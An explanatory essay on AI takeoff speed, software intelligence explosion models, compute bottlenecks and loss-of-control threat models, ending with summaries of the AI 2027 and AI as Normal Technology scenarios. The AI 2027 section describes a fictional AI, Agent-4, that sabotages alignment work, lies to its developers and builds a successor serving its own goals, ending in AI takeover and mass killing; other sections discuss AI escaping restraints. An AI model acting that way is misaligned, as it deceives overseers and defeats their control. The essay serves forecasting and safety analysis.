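# Gradual and rapid AI takeoff, and how safeguards and rules could slow a loss of control

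## What takeoff means and why its speed matters for control

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any person's. Nobody knows how long it would last, and estimates run from days to decades. Its length matters for safety because people can correct a mistake only after they have noticed it, worked out its cause and agreed on what to do. A company that took ten years to get from its first human-level system to a vastly superhuman one could study many generations of models in between, but if this took ten weeks, the vastly superhuman system might arrive before the safety team had finished testing the first one.

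Arguments about takeoff often confuse its start, its length and its shape. The start is the date at which AI first matches people, and predictions of it are called timelines. Takeoff speed refers to the length, which can vary independently of the start date. One person may expect human-level AI in 2027 and a thirty-year takeoff, while another expects human-level AI in 2060 and a one-week takeoff. The shape is whether ability climbs smoothly or jumps. Smooth progress can still be very fast. For example, software whose efficiency doubles every week is some 67 million times as efficient after half a year. But a sudden breakthrough might lift AI past people in one field and then lead to no further advances for years.

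In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that this confusion hides the main disagreement about risk. Many people who worry little about catastrophe now accept that human-level AI is close, but they doubt that it will transform the physical world soon afterwards.

### Measuring the speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separated a fast takeoff of minutes to days from a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries. Bostrom also offered a simple equation, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

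rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If human engineers supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a steady rate. If the system itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes exponential. Growth is faster than exponential if the system also gets easier to improve, and slower if the difficulty of finding further improvements rises quickly enough.

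Since 2014, the term "fast" has come to include takeoffs that last months, and "slow" to include those that last only a few years. In the "fast" view that Cotra describes, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and even in her "slow" view, the world changes beyond recognition within years. A rapid takeoff now usually means one that takes days to months, too fast for most institutions to respond while it happens. A gradual or slow takeoff takes years or decades, and AI has large effects on the world before it becomes far more capable than people.

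AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a sharper test in February 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for past cases that broke this pattern, in which output doubled over some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The estimates contain two such cases, neither of which is the Industrial Revolution. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, is less certain because the records are sparse.

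A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be much faster than current growth. To double in four years, an economy must grow by about 19 percent a year. The world economy has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years. A change as deep as industrialisation could happen within a decade and still count as a slow takeoff.

The test relies on economic output, which may reflect the change too late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and notes that the AI part can grow for a long time before it noticeably affects total output. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3 percent. The first one-year doubling begins a little over two years later. Total output rises by only about a quarter in the four years before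 that, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

A more serious version of the objection is that people most need to know when they will lose the ability to change course, and that moment may not coincide with an economic boom. Winning a political struggle, or persuading the authorities that a faulty safety method works, doesn't require the factories, robots, permits and customers needed to raise world output. European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before industrial growth took off. A defender of the test can answer that the economic signal may still come in time, because AI products reach the market much faster than steam engines did. That is possible, but the signal is a poor alarm to rely on.

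Cotra instead proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace of discovery over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work. People who expect a fast takeoff think the answer is centuries, after a short delay in which AI mainly improves its own software. People who expect a slow one think the feedback also has to run through chip factories and other physical industry, so it builds more gradually and there are visible signs beforehand. Sceptics expect the pace to change little, which amounts to no takeoff. The forecaster Thomas Larsen would rather drop the words "fast" and "slow" because they have several competing definitions. This is a fair complaint, since a claim about takeoff speed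 means little unless its author says what is being measured.

### The dispute over self-improvement

The idea of a rapid takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, built on this to describe an abrupt takeoff in which one project crosses some threshold, its system begins to improve itself, and it leaves everyone else behind before they can react. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought this unlikely. He believed most innovation consists of many small improvements spread across many firms, which copy and trade with one another, so no single project should be able to outgrow the rest of the economy.

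Christiano gave a different argument for a gradual takeoff. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a transformative AI would already have a large effect. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the strongest ones exist. They should also speed up AI research earlier, though by less. One objection comes from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science, so a small difference in design can evidently produce a vast difference in power. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI useful.

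*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Yudkowsky's answer, which is that progress may look smooth afterwards, once people know which quantity to plot, but not to those living through it. Even if Christiano is right about the curve, a trend that nobody has identified gives no warning. The speed of takeoff also affects what preparation is needed. If one team will build the decisive system in a short burst, nearly everything depends on whether that team has solved the technical problems beforehand. If takeoff is slower, governments and companies will make decisions throughout, and being able to influence those decisions matters more.

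People who expect a gradual takeoff can still see a high risk of losing control soon. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. Days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. He thought the chance of a takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

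These are one well-placed person's judgments, not measurements. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, said then that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The forecast is also in tension with slow takeoff as the 2018 test defines it. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence did arrive within twelve months and the economy then doubled in a year, the takeoff would be fast by the definition of Christiano himself, the leading advocate of slow takeoff.

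### Sudden and gradual loss of control

A takeover of the kind Christiano describes is one form of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Official definitions differ on whether this state must be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, compared a range of them and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility of recovery, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Their own scheme ranks events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, perhaps at great expense. "Strict"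 loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and of the utmost severity.

Loss of control can come suddenly, when a system escapes its restraints or seizes resources, or gradually, as people hand over one task after another until they can no longer take the work back. Stix and colleagues leave out one version of the gradual case, known as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many separate decisions without any AI rebelling. But their concept of a "state of vulnerability" connects the gradual and sudden cases. A society enters this state once AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, permissions and resources to cause a loss of control if something triggers it, such as a system with the wrong goals or a malfunction. Years of reasonable-looking decisions about access could therefore make a sudden loss of control possible.

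The speed of takeoff does not determine how control would be lost. A slow takeoff can end in a sudden seizure of power, but it also gives more time for a gradual handover of control. Safeguards against a sudden seizure, such as monitoring and emergency shutdown, offer little protection against a gradual handover, because there may never be an incident that prompts anyone to use them.

### What time during takeoff is worth

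A year in the middle of takeoff may help safety more than a year before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Smaller failures can show what a large one would look like. Legislators are more likely to act once they can see problems, and developers can use current models to help check newer ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because a later start might leave more unused computing power for a sudden surge.

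The weak point in that case is the assumption that starting earlier can make takeoff slower. Takeoff speed depends largely on how the technology behaves. A developer that hurries towards human-level AI certainly loses time before takeoff, and may not get any of it back during takeoff. The case for slowing down during takeoff does not need this assumption, because extra months are likely to help most once the systems worth studying exist, whatever the natural pace.

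Institutions would also be under the greatest strain during those months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years, and predicts that people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, about issues ranging from new weapons of mass destruction to the moral standing of digital minds. If that century of progress took five years, a law that needed two years to pass would take effect after forty years' worth of change.

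A slow takeoff does not guarantee safety. It gives more companies and countries time to build dangerous systems, and it is harder for many developers to agree than for a few. Businesses and governments may also come to depend on AI before anyone has shown that it is reliable. Warnings help only if people act on them, and after many minor incidents people can start to treat incidents as normal.

### Where a brake can act

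Pacing means controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed, without necessarily stopping development. A developer or a government can delay a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release to customers or the public.

Restrictions on training take effect earliest, before there is a model that could escape or be stolen. But researchers cannot study a model that does not exist, so a halt at this stage gives up some of the advantage of having time during takeoff.

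Restricting a model's release, or external deployment, protects the public from its direct effects but does much less to slow takeoff, because the company can still use the unreleased model to write code, run experiments and build its successor. Christiano told Patel that if a laboratory built very powerful AI and withheld it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. He wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

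Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own company, comes between the two. If AI research drives a rapid takeoff, the acceleration happens at this stage, where outsiders can see the least. A company could let its staff test a new model but not use it for research on the next one. This would interrupt the feedback while still allowing the company to study the model, but the company would give up the help that makes the model valuable to it.

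How much such a restriction would slow things depends on how much of the research AI is already doing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls one point on that scale the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is defined by the company's preference rather than by a test score, and a company could reach it without laying off any engineers.

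That makes the milestone both meaningful and hard to predict. The group first estimated when it would arrive from the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

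AI research requires deciding what to try and judging the results as well as writing code, so the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) continues past the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Its intermediate milestones include the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, and AI that beats top experts at virtually every task. The expected dates have changed quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

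Whether the last stretch would go as quickly is disputed. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. An AI that is superhuman at AI research may need data from other fields to become superhuman at everything else, and that data might be slow to collect however good the AI is at research. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the question. If it exists, a company could automate its own AI research and still be years from the end of takeoff.

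## A model of AI improving its own software

If a company automated its AI research, how long the rest of takeoff lasted would depend on whether the research then sped up or slowed down. Each improvement would make the AI a better researcher, so progress could keep accelerating without new computer chips, in what is called a software intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether one is likely in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed it with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also from Forethought.

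Software here means everything in an AI system apart from the hardware, including the architecture, training methods, data and tools built around the finished model. Both papers assume that the company gets no more chips after it automates research. This assumption is conservative, since companies would probably keep buying chips, but it isolates the feedback from better software, which is faster. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out.

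### The loop and its threshold

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. But the easiest discoveries come first, so the next doubling might take six papers, which two researchers need three months to write. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows.

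If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling comes sooner than the last. Discoveries still get harder, but the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on it) doubles once. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers have become better or faster to an equivalent degree. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the work less than doubles, and slows if r is below 1, because the work more than doubles.

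The equation follows from this definition. Let S be the level of software and Q the cumulative research effort, so that S is proportional to Q^r. Assume that chips are fixed, that AI does all the research, and that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work. Then Q grows at a rate proportional to S, because better software means more researchers. Combining the two gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

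time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next three take about 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 14 months in total. Software would be a thousand times better after ten doublings, a little over 13 months in, and the equation implies infinitely many more doublings in the following two weeks. That is impossible, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much however good the software is. A realistic model therefore needs a ceiling, and the important question is how far software could improve before reaching it.

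If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so a first doubling of 4 months is followed by doublings of 5.4, 7.2 and 9.8 months. Progress slows, but it may still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider this case with a first doubling of one month, which they think is plausible just after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times better in slightly less than a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the recent yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined. A company that stopped adding chips on the day it automated research might therefore still get another year of progress at the recent pace, starting from systems that could already replace its researchers.

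### Estimating r

Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research, but the definition of r also applies to human researchers. For example, r is about 2 if software efficiency doubles twice in the time that the number of researchers doubles once. Most of Eth and Davidson's estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

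| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of mathematical optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. It measures how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on how efficiently it can run them. As a broader check, Eth and Davidson looked at algorithms of every kind. The median type improved by 28 percent a year while the supply of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent, which suggests an r of 4. They advise against relying much on this estimate.

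Their overall guess was 1 to 4. They lowered it to 0.5 to 2 for a world where the number of chips stays fixed, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which may explain some of their success.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r depends heavily on such adjustments. They start with the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because efficient training produces more capable models as well as models that need less computing power. They raise it to 4 to account for techniques applied after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get easy discoveries from working at new scales of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect people and weaker AI to use up many of the remaining easy discoveries before full automation.

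Each step is reasonable, but the first two nearly triple the estimate and the last three then cut it by more than two thirds. The result is close to the starting point only because large, uncertain corrections happen to cancel out. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and estimate a chance of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate.

In a newer estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research ability as a single quantity, because that would imply that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already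 do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

Capability seems to be improving fast enough, with estimated returns of 3.45, although the 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values that are too low. It is much less clear whether efficiency is improving fast enough. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year while the staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4, so its estimated returns are 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges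 reflect only how much published estimates differ, and those estimates describe past AI development. Efficiency is also the least certain input. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools implies growth of about 9 percent a year, and another implies that efficiency more than triples each year.

In this model, a government or company could prevent an explosion by keeping the returns to efficiency at or below 1, however fast capability improved. On the central estimate, it would need to lower them by only about 6 percent. But if the true value were at the top of the range, the reduction would have to be 60 percent, so nobody yet knows whether a light restriction would be enough. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it never reaches full automation of research.

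### How much progress in a year

Full automation is where Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins. They imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast, which increases its research labour 900-fold. What happens next depends mainly on three quantities:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Drawing partly on surveys of AI researchers, they use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
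- The returns parameter, r, determines whether progress then accelerates or slows. The median is 1.2.
- The ceiling is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They use a range of 6 to 16 successive tenfold gains in training efficiency.

The estimate of the ceiling is the most speculative. It assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. It then adds guesses about how far human learning falls short of the best possible. In the simulation, r declines steadily as software approaches the ceiling, so even an explosion eventually slows.

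Unlike the simplified equation, the simulation also accounts for waste in parallel work. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace, because they duplicate some of each other's work and because research also needs experiments. Davidson and Houlden represent this with a number p, and each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The simplified equation sets p to 1, but their median is 0.3. The threshold for r is still 1, but the acceleration is much gentler. With r at 2 and a first doubling of 4 months, the series of doublings would end after about 40 months instead of 14.

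With r at its median of 1.2, each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the one before. Most of the speed in this central case therefore comes from the initial jump, which cuts software's doubling time from three months to about eleven days. The feedback does little more than sustain that pace until r falls below 1. In the first year, the size of the jump may matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

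In the simulation, the company has a 57 percent chance of making at least three years of AI progress in one year, and an 18 percent chance of making at least ten. Within four months, the chances are 41 percent for three years of progress and 12 percent for ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, and the first ChatGPT. These years are measured at the recent overall rate of progress, about half of which came from additional computing power. To match three years of progress through software alone, software would therefore have to improve about twice as much as it recently has in three years.

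Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its results to no more than one significant figure. It extrapolates smooth trends, so it would miss a completely new approach to AI or a sudden end to the current one. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model hardly changes the results, because the company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. A delay that the company could not shorten would matter more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a separate term for the delay before an improvement speeds up research.

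The simulated company also never pauses to understand its new systems, test their safety or consider legal risks. The probabilities therefore describe how fast AI might improve if nobody tried to slow it down. Rules based on hardware could easily miss such an acceleration, because a company could make its models far more dangerous without buying more chips or using more computing power for training. Eth and Davidson suggest limiting the pace of software progress. Companies would measure it and share the results with trusted outsiders. They would also agree not to exceed a certain speed, such as five times the recent rate, without strong security, close monitoring of the AI researchers and outside approval of major decisions.

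### The compute bottleneck

AI research is largely experimental, and experiments need computing power, or compute. A sceptic might therefore doubt that even millions of tireless AI researchers at one company would get much done, since they would all be waiting for the same chips. They could design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but after those gains, further discoveries would still get harder and need more experiments, so progress would slow.

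How serious this problem is depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, and a company adjusts its ratio of compute to researchers to minimise its costs. If the ratio rises by more than 1 percent, the elasticity is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes. If it rises by less than 1 percent, the elasticity is below 1 and they are complements. If the elasticity is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as an airline needs pilots and planes.

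In the standard economic model, if AI researchers and compute are complements, software progress has a maximum speed that the company cannot exceed without more compute, however many AI researchers it adds. Epoch AI noted that the elasticity between labour and machinery in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calculates that this elasticity would limit software progress to about six times its current speed. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits of between 2 and 100 times.

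Factories may be a poor guide to AI companies, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. In their model, if compute and researchers are substitutes, an explosion still requires an r above 1. If they are complements, each discovery must make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of people could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

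One study used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A second version of the model treated the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models as the important input, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional large experiments.

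The two versions give different results because they use different prices. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that compute could replace researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages did. By this measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because companies also use them to make their largest models more powerful, and an experiment that matches those models still takes the same share of the company's compute.

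Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. The version based on total compute has better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely.

The data have serious flaws, as the researchers acknowledge. The staff figures include people who do no research. The researchers estimated missing wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites, and they partly guessed which chips each company used. Their figures for research compute are the weakest. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and the researchers applied that ratio to all four companies in every year.

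If the ratio was wrong but constant, the estimates would not be affected, since the method depends on changes over time. If it varied, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. One reason to doubt the ratio is an estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Whitfill and Wu report that their findings held up in every check they tried, but in one check, a different way of calculating compute prices reduced the higher elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements in both versions.

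Davidson had already given several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than the evidence from manufacturing suggests:

- Economists usually estimate the elasticity from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two. In a software explosion it would change by many factors of ten, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula.
- Those estimates describe the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become cleverer and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.
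- Companies can reorganise their research around whatever they have plenty of. They could learn more from small experiments, or concentrate on techniques that need little compute, and only one such approach has to work.

Davidson also answers the argument about large experiments. Over the previous decade, the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run considerably fewer experiments near that size. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence about a world with a fixed supply of chips, because total compute kept rising throughout the decade and researchers could run more medium-sized experiments every year.

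Davidson concludes that a bottleneck would probably not matter much early in an explosion but could well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. The three years of progress in Davidson and Houlden's main result correspond to a factor of only about 1,000. So even a bottleneck that prevented the most extreme outcome could allow a takeoff too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

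### Experiments on the returns to research

More statistics of this kind are unlikely to settle the question, because small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the feedback does not yet seem strong enough, though the gain has been rising.

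This calculation uses r = 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both appear to have roughly tripled each year. If r were 2, which is well within the published range, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent and the feedback would already be strong enough.

To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. If a team with ten times the labour and the same chips got much further, the compute bottleneck would be weak, but if it hardly gained anything, the sceptics would be right. Randomising the amounts would keep the best teams from tending to get the most chips, which could distort the results. Assigning so many people and chips at random would be expensive, so the companies could vary only the amount of AI labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research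 managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

Another useful experiment would test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in very large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and how many large ones they can run would matter much less. But only a company with enough chips for a very large run can carry out the whole test.

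Companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that AI companies spend on running AI systems that do research, although this share largely determines how much a better model speeds up the work. They also ask companies to disclose the compute used to train models since 2024, which would show how quickly algorithms are improving.

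Even good data might not produce agreement. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants expected rapid progress to very advanced AI and others expected a plateau. Because the two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, each might fit the same new data into its own view. Randomised trials would be harder to explain away, particularly if both groups predicted the results beforehand. Companies would also need to repeat the trials, because r should fall as software approaches its limits. A value measured with today's models also may not apply to the AI that takes over the research.

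## Two published futures: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

A model of software progress leaves out most of how companies, governments and customers would respond to that progress. Two long accounts from April 2025 describe those responses and reach opposite conclusions. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells the story of a takeoff that a single company completes in about a year. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in charge of it.

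*AI 2027* describes somewhat faster progress than most of its writers expected, while *AI as Normal Technology* describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. The dates in *AI 2027* roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but his median had slipped to 2028 by the time they published. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote it, acknowledged in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that any story with that much detail is unlikely to come true exactly.

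### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that decides to build AI for AI research before anything else. Each of its models, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, helps develop the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues express this help as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as its staff would make in three months without AI. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips.

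| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant that needs supervision | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as top experts at research engineering but a weaker judge of what to try | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a better coder than any person | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any person | 50 |

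In March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. Progress is only four times as fast, because writing code is only part of research and the company has too few chips for all the experiments it would like to run. The multiplier rises over the summer, mainly because the models get better at choosing which experiments to run. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, even though they are also short of chips. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

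This is the feedback loop described in the previous section, with returns high enough to keep it accelerating. People outside the company see little of it. By the time OpenBrain releases a smaller, weaker version of Agent-3 in July, its internal systems are already well ahead. Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2 by then, and by autumn a Chinese rival is about two months behind OpenBrain.

### The decision about Agent-4

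In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When the researchers add random noise to Agent-4's internal activity, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Tools that read this activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. This evidence isn't proof, but Agent-4 is designing its own successor, so if its goals are wrong, the next model may inherit them. An employee leaks the findings to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

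In the "race" ending, the committee worries more about China and keeps using Agent-4 after quick retraining, which removes the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 behaves impeccably, wins officials' trust and gains control of a fast-growing robot economy. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

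In the "slowdown" ending, the committee cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory so they cannot coordinate. Outside researchers join the safety team and catch Agent-4 lying. The company shuts it down, returns to an older model and builds new ones that must reason in readable English. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic rivals to preserve the American lead. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, only months later than in the other ending, but it obeys the committee. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power.

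The committee's choice is about internal deployment. OpenBrain was not selling Agent-4, so a law against selling it would have changed neither ending. The slowdown might also be harder in reality than in the story, where the warning signs appear before Agent-5 exists and the researchers need only a few months to find a method that works. Neither assumption follows from the multipliers, and a pause of the same length could fail if either were false. The group presented the scenario as a prediction rather than a recommendation, and published its own plan for slowing development in 2026.

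### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages in AI's progress from the laboratory to widespread use. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is turning those methods into products and applications people can use. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use them, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, often with changes to jobs, organisations and laws. A better model speeds up invention immediately, but the later stages have their own limits.

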